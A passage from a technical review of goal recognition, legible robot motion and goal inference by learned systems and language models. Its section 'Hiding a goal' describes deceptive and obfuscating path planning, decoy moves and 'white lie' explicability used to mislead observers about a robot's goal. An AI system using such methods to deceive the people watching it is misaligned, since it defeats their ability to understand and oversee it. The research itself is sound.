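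Uncertainty about the goal can change which route the robot should take. If the observer knows that the goal is A, they can predict the rest of either route to A after the first step, so the robot may as well take the lower-cost one through J. If the observer doesn't know the goal, the rest of the route through J has a probability of only 0.477 after the first step. The other route has a cost one unit higher, but it leads only to A, so its first step reveals both the goal and the rest of the path.

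An observer can sometimes foresee every remaining move without knowing the goal. Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that may be delivering coffee or mail, can move only down, left or right, and never visits a square twice. After one five-move opening, only one path remains, and it is the same for both goals. Knowing that path is enough for someone who only wants to stay out of the robot's way, although the opening is neither legible nor explicable.

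### Learning what people expect

All of these planners assume that the observer's costs are known. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, for example, still equates the most predictable path with the cheapest one. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, consider this too restrictive, because people rarely have an explicit cost in mind and need not imagine the robot's planning process at all. They define predictability as

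(1/N) × log P(trajectory | goal, context)

where N is the number of steps and P describes what people expect. To estimate P, they propose collecting movements that people demonstrate or approve for a known goal and fitting a model to them. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method from the taxi studies, is one option. People can also correct the robot while it moves. The expectation model then multiplies the probability of each trajectory by the probability that nobody would intervene.

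Pagliarani and colleagues call the result a proxy and recommend checking it against how well people anticipate the robot. This matters because people may intervene in a movement they foresaw but didn't like. Likewise, a demonstration shows how someone would like the robot to move, which may not be how they expect it to move.

Other researchers build predictability into how a robot learns or plans. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and its designers often encourage it to act randomly so it explores. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) instead penalize the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about each next step. The resulting agents were more predictable and still performed nearly optimally in tasks inspired by human–robot interaction.

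A low entropy rate helps most when people have had time to learn the robot's habits. A robot that always takes the same one of the four routes from J to B has an entropy rate of zero, but someone seeing it for the first time has only a one in four chance of guessing which route it will take. The t-predictable planner was designed for such first-time observers. Maze participants learned an agent's fixed habits within a few trials, so this disadvantage may not last long in simple surroundings.

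In *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, 2024), each robot applies a general prediction model to itself and favours plans that match the prediction. In tests with several robots, this reduced planning effort and produced trajectories that scored better on the planning objective. It also helped in driving experiments that used data from human drivers, even when only one vehicle planned this way. The driving results show better coordination, but they don't directly show whether people found the vehicle easier to predict.

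A robot can also signal its next move. Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, gave an industrial arm eyes, arrows or no signal, and asked people to predict where it would move. In both of their laboratory studies, people looked at the target earlier and predicted it faster when the eyes reliably pointed to it. When the eyes or arrows did not match the arm's movement, people were temporarily slower to look at the target and to respond.

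## What happens when no goal the observer has in mind fits?

Suppose the small table is much wider and the hand moves right eight times. It is level with the green object after two moves and ends six squares past it. Reaching the green object would take 16 moves in all instead of 4, and reaching the red one would take 19 instead of 3. With β = 1, the cheapest-completion approximation gives this prefix a weight of e^−12 for green and e^−16 for red. Both weights are tiny, but the first is about 55 times the second, so the observer gives green a probability of 0.98.

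The observer was exactly as sure after two moves as it is now, because the six pointless moves since then counted equally against both goals. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, however badly all of them fit. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) points out that the standard definition of goal recognition requires the true goal to be on the list.

Some formulas give the leading goal a higher probability as the behaviour gets stranger. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) proved that Ramírez and Geffner's formula does this when extra waste raises the cost difference Δ by the same amount for every goal. This happens because the 1 in the denominator of 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ)) lowers the best-fitting goal's share of the probability most when Δ is small and has little effect when Δ is large. In one of their examples,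 an agent sets off towards one of three goals and then walks in loops. With β = 0.1, the leading goal has a probability of 0.42 before the first loop, 0.47 after it and 0.48 after nine.

A planner designed to be legible can exploit the same flaw. If the office robot in Sreedharan and colleagues' example goes far enough out of its way, it can no longer reach the mail. An observer who considers only mail and coffee as possible goals then has to conclude that its goal is the coffee, but a real office manager might well conclude that the robot was broken.

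### The unknown model

To handle this case, Sreedharan and colleagues give the observer one more hypothesis, the unknown model (M0), which stands for "none of the models I had in mind". Under M0, every possible behaviour has the same small probability, as if the agent acted at random. The observer normally gives M0 a lower prior than the other models. Belief in M0 rises when the agent does something that every other model makes even less likely.

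With M0 in the set, explicability becomes a probability instead of a distance from an expected plan:

explicability(prefix) = Σ P(M | prefix), over all models M except M0

legibility(prefix) = Σ P(M | prefix), over the models M except M0 that have the true goal

Every term of the second sum is also in the first and no term is negative, so legibility can never exceed explicability. Inexplicable behaviour is therefore always illegible. But illegible behaviour can still be explicable. For example, two forward moves (FF) are perfectly explicable but leave the observer unsure which object the hand is heading for.

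The legibility sum can include several models, because an observer might think, for example, that the robot wants the green object but be unsure whether its cable is long or short. If none of the observer's models includes the robot's true goal, the sum is empty and nothing the robot does will be legible.

For the hand that moved right eight times, suppose that M0 has a prior of 0.01 and gives the prefix a probability of 0.001.

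| | Green | Red | M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 |
| Likelihood of the prefix | e^−12 | e^−16 | 0.001 |
| Probability without M0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | – |
| Probability with M0 | 0.23 | 0.004 | 0.76 |

Green is still 55 times more likely than red, but the observer now thinks the hand is probably doing something else. The prefix has an explicability of 0.24 and, if the goal is green, a legibility of 0.23.

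### How much depends on the assumptions about M0?

The value of 0.76 depends heavily on two numbers that nobody has measured.

| Prior of M0 | Likelihood under M0 | Probability of green | Probability of M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.74 | 0.24 |

The likelihood is the harder of the two to choose. The wide table allows infinitely many plans, and no distribution can give them all the same positive probability. A designer could instead assume that the unknown agent picks each move at random. With three moves to choose from, eight moves to the right then have a probability of 1/6,561, or about 0.00015, and the probability of M0 falls from 0.76 to 0.33.

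The cheapest-completion weights e^−12 and e^−16 are both too high. These errors largely cancel when the observer compares green with red, but not when it compares either with M0, which has no such error. The softmax rule avoids the problem because it gives each move a proper probability. The next table uses this rule with β = 1, a prior of 0.01 for M0, and random moves under M0.

| Moves to the right | Green, without M0 | Green, with M0 | M0 |
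|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

M0 has almost no effect while the hand is on an efficient route to the green object, but it becomes the most probable explanation within a few moves once the hand has gone past. The probability of green peaks after two moves, so swinging wider would not make the motion more legible. M0 therefore serves the same purpose as the fixed cost limit on legible motion.

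The point at which M0 takes over also depends on β. An observer who expects a noisier agent, with β = 0.5, still gives green 0.50 after eight moves and M0 only 0.45. A long enough detour will still make M0 more probable than any listed goal if β is high enough for wasteful moves to be less likely than they would be by chance. A designer has to find out from a particular person how long a detour that person will tolerate.

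### Three studies with an office robot

Sreedharan and colleagues tested three consequences of the framework with participants recruited online. One is that a path should seem less explicable if the robot passed up many better ones. A study with two nearly identical maps supports this: the same path surprised participants slightly more on the map with more alternatives.

Explicability should also be the same whether one model or several explain the behaviour, since it is a sum. Participants saw the first part of a path that could lead either to both the coffee and the mail or only to the coffee. The researchers limited the robot's moves so tightly that the map had only about 23 possible paths, and calculated an explicability of 0.991 for the first case and 0.990 for the second. (The priors in this calculation add up to 0.9, probably because of a slip, but correcting them barely changes the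 result.)

Participants rated their surprise on a seven-point scale. The average was 2.22 for the 32 who saw a path that fitted both goals and 1.87 for the 31 who saw one that fitted only the coffee. The difference was not significant (p = 0.4), but this doesn't show that the two paths were equally surprising. Given that p-value, the data are compatible with the two-goal path being anywhere from about half a point less surprising to more than a point more surprising. Both averages are also near the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

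In an experiment on the link between explicability and legibility, participants saw a robot take either a direct path towards the coffee or a detour after which it could no longer reach the mail. Of the 31 who saw the direct path, 28 said that the robot wanted the coffee. Of the 30 who saw the detour, 27 said that it wanted neither the coffee nor the mail, although a planner that considered only those two goals would have rated the detour very legible.

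This is good evidence that people can abandon a list of goals when the behaviour fits none of them. It is weaker evidence of how readily they do so, because the instructions mentioned that the robot might have other tasks, and the picture showed a plant and a rubbish bin, with each path heading towards one of them. The researchers did not run a version without these hints. Some participants may also have thought the robot was going to the plant or the bin, which would mean they had come up with a new goal rather than settled on M0.

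Inefficient movement does not always confuse people. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* discusses earlier experiments by Berkovitz in which people often identified a goal quickly and correctly from motion that was far from optimal, and took longer with optimal motion. M0 can account for this, as the table above shows, but only if its prior and likelihood give enough probability to useful detours.

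### Becoming less sure instead

An observer can react to strange behaviour by lowering β instead of adding a hypothesis. For each goal, Masters and Sardina divide the optimal cost by the cost of reaching the goal through the observed actions. They take the highest ratio as a measure of how rational the agent seems, raise it to a power γ, and use the result as β. They also remove the 1 from Ramírez and Geffner's formula, so extra waste no longer makes the observer more confident.

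For the hand that moved right eight times, the ratio is 4/16 for green and 3/19 for red. With γ = 2, β becomes (1/4)², or about 0.06, and the probability of green falls from 0.98 to 0.56. In the looping example, the leading goal has a probability of 0.98 before the first loop, 0.58 after one loop and 0.34 after nine, when the three goals are almost equally probable.

This method keeps the goals in the same order and needs no prior for an unknown model. But it ends up rating all the listed goals about equally likely, which is also correct for an agent that has just set off and revealed nothing about its goal. A robot meant to help should wait if the person has just set off, but ask or look for other goals if none of its goals fits. It can't distinguish these cases from the probabilities alone, but it can from the low β. Masters and Sardina suggest using a drop in confidence to flag possible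 deception.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) uses a similar signal for a robot arm that learns from people pushing it. The robot estimates β separately for each hypothesis about what the person wants. If β is low for all of them, none explains the push well, and the robot learns less from it. The paper acknowledges that the robot cannot tell whether the right goal is missing or its model of how people pursue goals is wrong. M0 has the same limitation. An observer who doesn't know about a cable on the table may find every goal improbable, even if the right goal is among them and only the assumed costs are wrong.

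### Coming up with new goals

With M0, the observer can infer that a goal is missing from the list, but not which one. People usually go on to guess the missing goal. If a guest walks past both the coffee and the mail, the host starts to wonder whether the guest is looking for the bathroom.

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) modelled how an observer might think of new candidate goals while watching. Participants saw somebody stack lettered blocks and tried to guess the word. Earlier versions of this task listed 5 to 20 possible words. In this version, the word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities.

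The model extends Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the program that keeps a set of weighted hypotheses about an agent's goal and plan. After each action, the model proposes a few new words by completing a partial word on the table, using statistics about which letters tend to follow each other. It then works out how someone spelling each new word would have acted from the beginning, and weights the word by how well this explains all the actions so far. The weight also corrects for how likely the model was to propose the word, so that a word doesn't seem probable just because it was easy to generate. Finally, the model draws a small set of hypotheses to keep from the old and new ones.

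If someone is spelling out I-N-K, for example, an observer will quickly think of "pink". If the person then puts a T on top of the P, "pink" still completes the letters but is no longer a plausible goal, because someone who needed the P would not have covered it. An observer who only completes words would keep guessing "pink", while one who also considers efficiency would drop it.

Each of 100 participants played 8 of 16 scenarios and could add or remove guesses as the stack grew. The researchers compared these guesses with each model's probabilities using an overlap score from 0 to 1.

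| Method | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Proposing and filtering, two hypotheses at a time | 0.35 |
| Full Bayesian inference over every possible word | 0.31 |
| Completing words without considering efficiency | 0.30–0.32 |
| One half of the participants compared with the other | 0.44 |

The model with only two hypotheses at a time matched people better than the one that considered every word, and it made some of the same mistakes. When the first few letters suggested the wrong word, both people and the model favored that word for too long. When an obvious completion was irrational, both were considerably more accurate than the method that only completed words.

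The differences in overlap are small, and no model came close to the agreement among people. The researchers also excluded 139 of the 800 sets of responses because the participants had only added guesses and never removed any. The instructions did tell participants to remove words they no longer considered likely, but the exclusion makes people look more like a model that discards old hypotheses.

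Stacking letters also suits this approach unusually well, because the partial words are visible and a dictionary contains all the goals. If somebody were sorting the blocks by colour, the program would keep proposing words. An observer who can propose goals therefore still has a use for M0, as a sign that they are proposing the wrong kind of goal. Sreedharan and colleagues see a need for both M0 and new proposals over longer periods. They suggest that a person surprised by a robot once may form a new hypothesis about it and be less surprised the next time.

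*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that helps someone who has said only that they want, say, a quick Italian dinner. A language model adds and drops possible dishes as the person talks and cooks. The robot asks a question if its uncertainty about the dish exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the previous question. In cooking tasks with no fixed list of dishes, it made significantly fewer mistakes than versions that used only words or only actions. It also did better than the method in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025), which proposes, removes and ranks goals using conversation alone.

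### When the movement is the goal

Some behaviour isn't aimed at an object or place. In *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) showed people an animated character that repeatedly jumped and moved to one side. In one version, the character seemed to be sorting coloured balls, with boxes nearby. In the other, it made the same movements in an empty space. Across three experiments, people concluded that the movements themselves were the goal only if they seemed intentional and were not an efficient way to achieve anything else.

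Schachner and Carey explain this in much the same way as Sreedharan and colleagues explain M0. Any movement could be somebody's goal, so the observer must divide the prior for such goals among a huge number of possible movements, and each one gets very little. The observer therefore prefers an ordinary goal whenever one fits. But if Tim is dancing, the observer should expect the pattern to continue, whereas under M0 every next move is equally likely. An observer with only M0 would notice that a dancing robot was not fetching anything, but would never learn the pattern of the dance.

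### Hiding a goal

A robot that can calculate what an observer will believe can also use the calculation to mislead. In the framework of Sreedharan and colleagues, deceptive behaviour gives the robot's true model a low probability, while obfuscating behaviour leaves the observer as uncertain as possible:

deception(prefix) ∝ −P(true model | prefix)

obfuscation(prefix) ∝ H(M | prefix)

The entropy H is highest when all the models are equally probable. If the hand is heading for the green object, a first move to the left is deceptive, because the softmax observer with β = 1 then gives green a probability of only 0.12. Starting with two forward moves is obfuscating, because it leaves the probability at 0.50, and it requires no extra moves.

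The first formula doesn't quite capture deception. If M0 is in the set, the eight moves to the right give green a probability of 0.01, so they score as highly deceptive. But the observer has only realised that they don't know the hand's goal, which isn't a false belief, and they may start watching more closely. Deceiving an observer who accepts that none of their candidate goals may fit therefore requires moves that a false goal would explain.

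Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, distinguish "showing the false", as a decoy does, from "hiding the real". They measure how long a path deceives by its last deceptive point, the last place where the true goal is not yet more probable than every other goal. With the cheapest-completion approximation, this point comes after the two forward moves on FFRR and at the starting square on RRFF. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Masters and Sardina also show that within a certain distance of the goal, deception is no longer worthwhile and the agent should head straight there.

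These calculations assume an unsuspecting observer. This assumption is still common. For example, *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) models the adversary as a passive observer who expects agents to take an optimal path. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) instead considers an observer who can learn from repeated encounters, so a decoy that works once may be useless the next time.

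Explicable behaviour can also mislead, because a robot whose true model is not among the observer's models can still act as one of them predicts and so reinforce a false belief. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a white lie, since the aim is only to make the interaction easier. They also describe a stricter version in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal for its true goal and abilities, and picks the one that best fits the observer's expectations. The robot then lies only by omission, because it would have had good reason to act that way even if nobody had been watching.

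### When the observer knows the robot is signalling

So far the observer has assumed that the robot is only trying to get something done. An observer who knows that the robot is also trying to show its goal may forgive a detour that would otherwise count towards M0. Sreedharan and colleagues note that M0 is still needed in this case, and that the observer now also has to reason about what the robot believes about the observer.

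People adjust their actions in this way. *Showing versus doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments in which people systematically changed how they did a task when teaching it. *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020) models both sides of such a demonstration. A literal observer applies ordinary inverse planning, assuming that the demonstrator cares only about the task. The demonstrator chooses actions partly for their effect on the literal observer's beliefs. A pragmatic observer knows this and infers which goal would have led someone who wanted to be understood to act this way.

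Suppose the small table also holds a third, white object two squares straight ahead of the hand, and the hand moves forward. Moving forward is the first step of the only optimal plan for white, two of the three optimal plans for red and half of those for green. A strict literal observer who considered the three objects equally likely at the start gives white a probability of 0.46. A pragmatic observer concludes that the goal must be white, because a hand trying to show that its goal was red would have moved left, and one trying to show that its goal was green would have moved right.

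An observer may first have to work out whether the agent is signalling. Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) propose in *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* that people recognise a signal by its poor fit with any practical goal. Their participants watched a dot that represented a person walking, and judged whether the person was trying to communicate with somebody watching from above. The further a path departed from the shortest one, the more communicative it seemed (the correlation was 0.80, and 0.87 in a replication). Repeating a movement had the same effect. When the researchers added borders that explained the same odd paths, the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 out of 7.

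Like the explicability score, their model adds up how well every practical goal explains the path, but the alternative is communication instead of M0. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.77. However, the question itself suggested communication. Other participants, who saw the same paths in a setting where communication was unlikely, did not find it significantly harder to think of a practical explanation for the odder ones. The same detour can therefore seem like a message, an errand or a fault, depending on what the observer thinks the agent might be doing.

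An observer can also recognise a signal without understanding it. *Understanding others' distal goals from proximal communicative actions* reports that people could match differences in the speed of a simple movement to distant targets they never saw, and did so more consistently when the differences were exaggerated. A robot that relies on such signals has to know whether its observer is pragmatic or literal. If it moves straight ahead to indicate the white object, a pragmatic observer will be certain of its goal, while a literal one will think it more likely that the robot wants one of the other two objects.

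## Can learned systems and language models infer goals from partial plans?

For most of the observer models so far, a researcher wrote the possible goals, the available actions and their costs by hand. This is easy for a small table but hard for a real kitchen. One alternative is to train a neural network on past behaviour to predict the goal directly. Another is to describe the situation to a large language model and ask what the agent wants. In hybrid systems, a language model supplies what a researcher would otherwise write, and Bayesian inverse planning infers the goal.

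### Networks trained on past behaviour

ToMnet, which Rabinowitz and colleagues presented in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), was an early network of this kind. According to *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), ToMnet learned to predict several kinds of agents with different preferences and ways of acting. It could then predict an agent's likely behavior after seeing only a few of its actions. ToMnet didn't need a hand-written model of planning, but its representation of an agent was hard to interpret because it had no separate entries for beliefs and desires.

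*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes a later network, GRNet, which learns from example plans to predict the goal from a partial sequence of actions. GRNet is fast and accurate, but it needs new training data for every kind of planning problem.

Some recent studies test networks on true prefixes of different lengths. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) gives an example with 11 everyday actions. The system observes someone open a bottle, fan themselves, make a phone call, play with the phone, yawn and stretch, and must infer the person's overall intention. Its first choice was correct 67.2% of the time after a quarter of an episode and 81.4% after three quarters. After a quarter, a simple program that used only the names of the observed actions did almost as well. The full system was also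 given these names, so a robot that had to recognise the actions from video would have a harder task.

Accuracy shows how often the first choice is right, but a robot also needs to know how far to trust it. An observer is well calibrated if, for example, the goals it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be correct 70% of the time. *HiVAE* (2026) uses a measure that takes this into account, the Brier score:

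Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability the observer gives to goal i, and yᵢ is 1 for the true goal and 0 for all others. Lower scores are better. If two goals are equally likely, an observer who gives each a probability of 0.5 scores 0.5 whichever is correct. An observer who gives 0.9 to one goal and 0.1 to the other scores 0.02 if the first is correct and 1.62 if it is not, which averages 0.82. *HiVAE* calculates this score after 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of a path that could end at any of 3,185 places.

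*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) compares networks directly with inverse planning. In its simulations, each pedestrian walks to one of 24 places and may wrongly believe that some are closed. The network receives ten earlier walks by the same pedestrian, five recent ones and the start of the current one. It first estimates what the pedestrian likes and which places they think are open. For instance, someone who has stopped visiting a place they used to visit often may think it has closed. The network then predicts the destination from these estimates and the start of the current walk.

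This design lets a researcher change one estimated belief and see how the prediction changes. Marking a place as closed lowered its predicted likelihood as a destination, though the effect was complicated. The network predicted destinations better than networks not trained on beliefs and desires, and about as well as one that was trained on them but did not have to base its prediction on its estimates of them.

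Doering and colleagues used Bayesian inverse planning as an approximate upper limit on performance, because the simulated pedestrians take nearly shortest paths, as that method assumes. The experiment therefore can't show whether a network would do better than inverse planning with real people, who may not fit the assumption. Training also used the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which are not available for real people.

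### Asking a language model directly

Gusmão and colleagues gave language models planning problems written in PDDL, a list of possible goals, and some of the agent's actions. The models had to score each goal, with the scores adding up to one. An answer counted as correct if the true goal had the highest score or tied for it. The observed actions were sampled from the whole plan, so they were not a true prefix until the model was given all of them.

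The table gives the percentage of correct answers over four kinds of problem. The comparison method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already achieved.

| Actions seen | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 44.3 |
| 30% | 59.4 | 68.5 | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| 50% | 69.0 | 76.7 | 45.5 | 36.4 |
| 70% | 87.4 | 85.6 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
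| 100% | 98.8 | 96.9 | 78.5 | 44.8 |

With 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, named an average of 4.9 goals as equally likely, compared with 1.3 for the landmark method. It seems to beat the landmark method at this stage if an answer gets full credit for including the correct goal, but the landmark method leads by 39% to 28% if credit is divided among the tied goals. GPT-5.4 became less accurate between 10% and 30% of the actions because it narrowed its answer from 4.6 goals to 2.0 and often dropped the right one.

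Gusmão and colleagues conclude that the models have enough knowledge about these problems but differ in how well they combine evidence as it grows. The test may have made the task look harder than it is, because the prompt did not mention that actions could be missing. Some models identified an action that should have been impossible, then gave every goal the same score or refused to answer. An observer who has seen every action so far would not have this difficulty.

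GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The gap between them may partly reflect how much reasoning each did before answering.

MMToM-QA is a test based on videos and descriptions of a person looking for an object at home. It has 300 questions about the person's beliefs and 300 about their goal, each with two possible answers. In *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 answered 98% of the belief questions correctly but only 50% of the goal questions, no better than chance. People scored 97.5% on the belief questions and 88.5% on the goal questions. The system answers each question once, so the test does not measure how accuracy changes as the search goes on.

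A model that scores near 50% is not necessarily guessing. Gelpí and colleagues reported that the older GPT-4 scored between 43% and 48% on three types of goal question but only 2.7% on a fourth, in which the person's belief had changed. Guessing would have produced a score of about 50% on the fourth type too, so GPT-4 must have consistently chosen the wrong answer there.

### The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine

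Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, divided the work between a language model and a planner. In their scenarios, a contestant called Alice is trying to reach a gold, silver or bronze trophy, which may be behind locked doors. A short text describes the course, its rules and what Alice has done so far. NIPE then works as follows:

1. GPT-3.5 translates the text into code, using two or three examples as a guide. The program rejects code that is invalid and asks for another translation.
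2. Sentences about the layout become conditions, and the program draws a map that meets them. Sentences about the rules become PDDL actions. A rule that keys open only doors of the same colour, for instance, becomes a precondition for unlocking a door.
3. Sentences about Alice become either single moves or subgoals, such as having picked up a key.
4. Each trophy gets a prior probability in proportion to 1 divided by the cost of reaching it, so nearby trophies start out more likely.
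5. A standard search algorithm called A* finds the lowest cost of reaching each trophy after each action Alice could take. The softmax rule turns these costs into action probabilities.
6. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the probabilities of what Alice did.

GPT-3.5 never has to judge what Alice wants. In one scenario, the gold trophy is 5 steps east of Alice, the silver is 3 steps south and the bronze is 5 steps west of the silver. Alice takes one step south. If β is 1 and Alice can move freely in four directions, the calculation gives these results:

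| Trophy | Prior | Probability of a step south | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Silver | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Bronze | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The researchers recruited 46 people and compared their ratings in 18 scenarios with NIPE's probabilities. NIPE's correlation with the human ratings was 0.93, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 when the language models answered directly. Each scenario described an unfinished attempt and required one judgement, so the study did not track how beliefs changed.

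The language models did worst when the rules were unusual. When keys opened only doors of a *different* colour, GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's. In another scenario, the silver trophy was 3 steps south of Alice and the bronze one was 5 steps south. After she walked 4 steps south, people and NIPE favoured the bronze trophy because she had passed the silver one, but both language models favoured silver.

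These results show that the division of labour worked, but they are poor evidence about current language models. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long out of date, and the researchers did not ask them to reason step by step.

### Changing the rules of the puzzle

*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) presents LIRAS, a later system that also works from pictures. LIRAS uses Gemini 2.0 Flash, a relatively small model, to read each square of a picture and write a description of the world and the agent. An extended version of Sequential Inverse Plan Search then does the inference.

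Much of the testing used the gem puzzle with different rules about keys. People and models saw part of a player's path and rated, once per path, how likely the player was to want each of four gems. The table gives correlations with people's average ratings. In the third column, Gemini wrote the same description but also made the final judgement. The last column compares the ratings of one half of the participants with those of the other.

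| Rule | LIRAS | Gemini judges from its own description | OpenAI o3 alone | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Each door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Keys can be reused | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Two players work together | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

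In one puzzle, the player walks past some nearby keys towards a blue key further away. If each key opens only one door, people think the player wants gem B. If keys can be reused, the blue key also gives access to gem A, so people rate A and B about equally likely. LIRAS's ratings changed in the same way. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before it answers, rated A and B similarly when keys were single-use and strongly favored B when they were reusable.

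The third column shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash still needed a program to do the inference even when it had a good description of the world. This may not be true of stronger models. o3 had slightly higher correlations than LIRAS in two of the five puzzles and in a separate task about the difficulty of crossing different terrain, although the abstract says that LIRAS outperformed other leading models in all domains. LIRAS had a much clearer lead in the food-truck task, with correlations of 0.80 for beliefs and 0.75 for desires, compared with 0.52 and 0.45 for o3.

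### Letting the language model estimate likelihoods

NIPE and LIRAS need a complete description of the world before they can plan in it. Other hybrids use the language model to estimate how likely each action would be under each possible goal, then combine these estimates with Bayes' rule.

Gelpí and colleagues call their version LAIP. In one test, an agent passes an open Chinese restaurant on the way to a Japanese one, sees that the Japanese one is closed, and returns to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that the agent likes Japanese food most and Chinese food second. LAIP gave this explanation a 48% probability, whereas GPT-4o, the model it used, gave it 1% when prompted directly. Although the test ends with the agent eating, LAIP updated its probabilities after every move, and they changed most at the move the researchers had expected to be most revealing.

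The researchers also let the language models apply Bayes' rule themselves. This made almost no difference with GPT-4o, but two smaller models did significantly worse. Hybrids may therefore rely less on ordinary code as language models improve.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also let the language model decide what to infer. The program begins with the agent's latest action and a few hidden variables, such as its goal. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable, such as a belief, or an earlier action. It looks for the model with the highest value of

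−H(answer) − α × number of hidden variables

H is the entropy of the answer's probabilities, so the first term favours confident answers and the second favours simple models. With GPT-4o, AutoToM averaged 81% over five theory-of-mind tests, compared with 63% for GPT-4o alone. Always including every earlier action took more computation and reduced accuracy. But the formula gives confident answers a higher score whether or not they are correct. If the agent's latest action clearly suggests the wrong goal, the program may stop before it uses earlier evidence.

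Liao and colleagues' hybrid records what each person could have seen or heard, then adjusts the likelihoods to match. It increased GPT-5.4's score on the MMToM-QA goal questions from 50% to 91%, slightly above the human score. Liao and colleagues describe the adjustments as heuristic and warn that the resulting scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities.

### Planning only during training

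A robot may have to update its guess every second, and hybrids can be too slow for that because they query a language model many times. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, therefore use inverse planning to train a small language model, which afterwards answers in a single step. The model reads a prefix and writes several possible goals, each with a probability qᵢ. Training needs no record of the true goal, because the reward depends on how well the suggested goals explain the observed actions:

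reward = Σ qᵢ × ln(P(actions | goal i) × P(goal i)) − Σ qᵢ × ln qᵢ

In the junction example, the likelihood of the step to J is 0.731 for goal A and 0.800 for goal B. If the two goals have equal priors, a model that is certain of B gets a reward of −0.92. A model gets the highest possible reward, −0.27, by assigning A a probability of 0.477, which is the posterior given by Bayes' rule. Without the second sum, certainty about B would get the highest reward.

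In a simulated home, a helper that used MindZero's guesses made a simulated person's tasks 19.1% faster. Training the model without the second sum reduced the gain to 5.2%, and letting the model suggest only one goal at a time reduced it to 10.3%.

The helper saw only the agent's actions so far, and the researchers measured the accuracy of its goal guesses throughout each task. In a grid world where the helper had to infer which two blocks an agent wanted to put together, MindZero's accuracy rose steadily and the agent finished up to 24.5% faster. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash gave no benefit there, because their guesses kept changing and so the helper kept switching direction. In the simulated home, Gemini 3 Flash gave a gain of 17.7%, close to MindZero's. The researchers used versions of the large models that did not reason at length, since the helper had to respond in real time.

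Twelve people then did four household tasks in the simulator. They were 23.4% faster with Gemini 3 Flash and 19.7% faster with MindZero, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant. They were only 2.6% faster with the small model that MindZero started from.

### Deciding when to stop watching

An observer may also use a partial plan to learn about the world. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) had about 200 people play a treasure hunt. To pass a barrier, players needed an amulet from one of several wizards. They didn't know which wizard had it, but a second player did. At each turn they could either move or watch the second player take a step, which carried a smaller penalty than moving.

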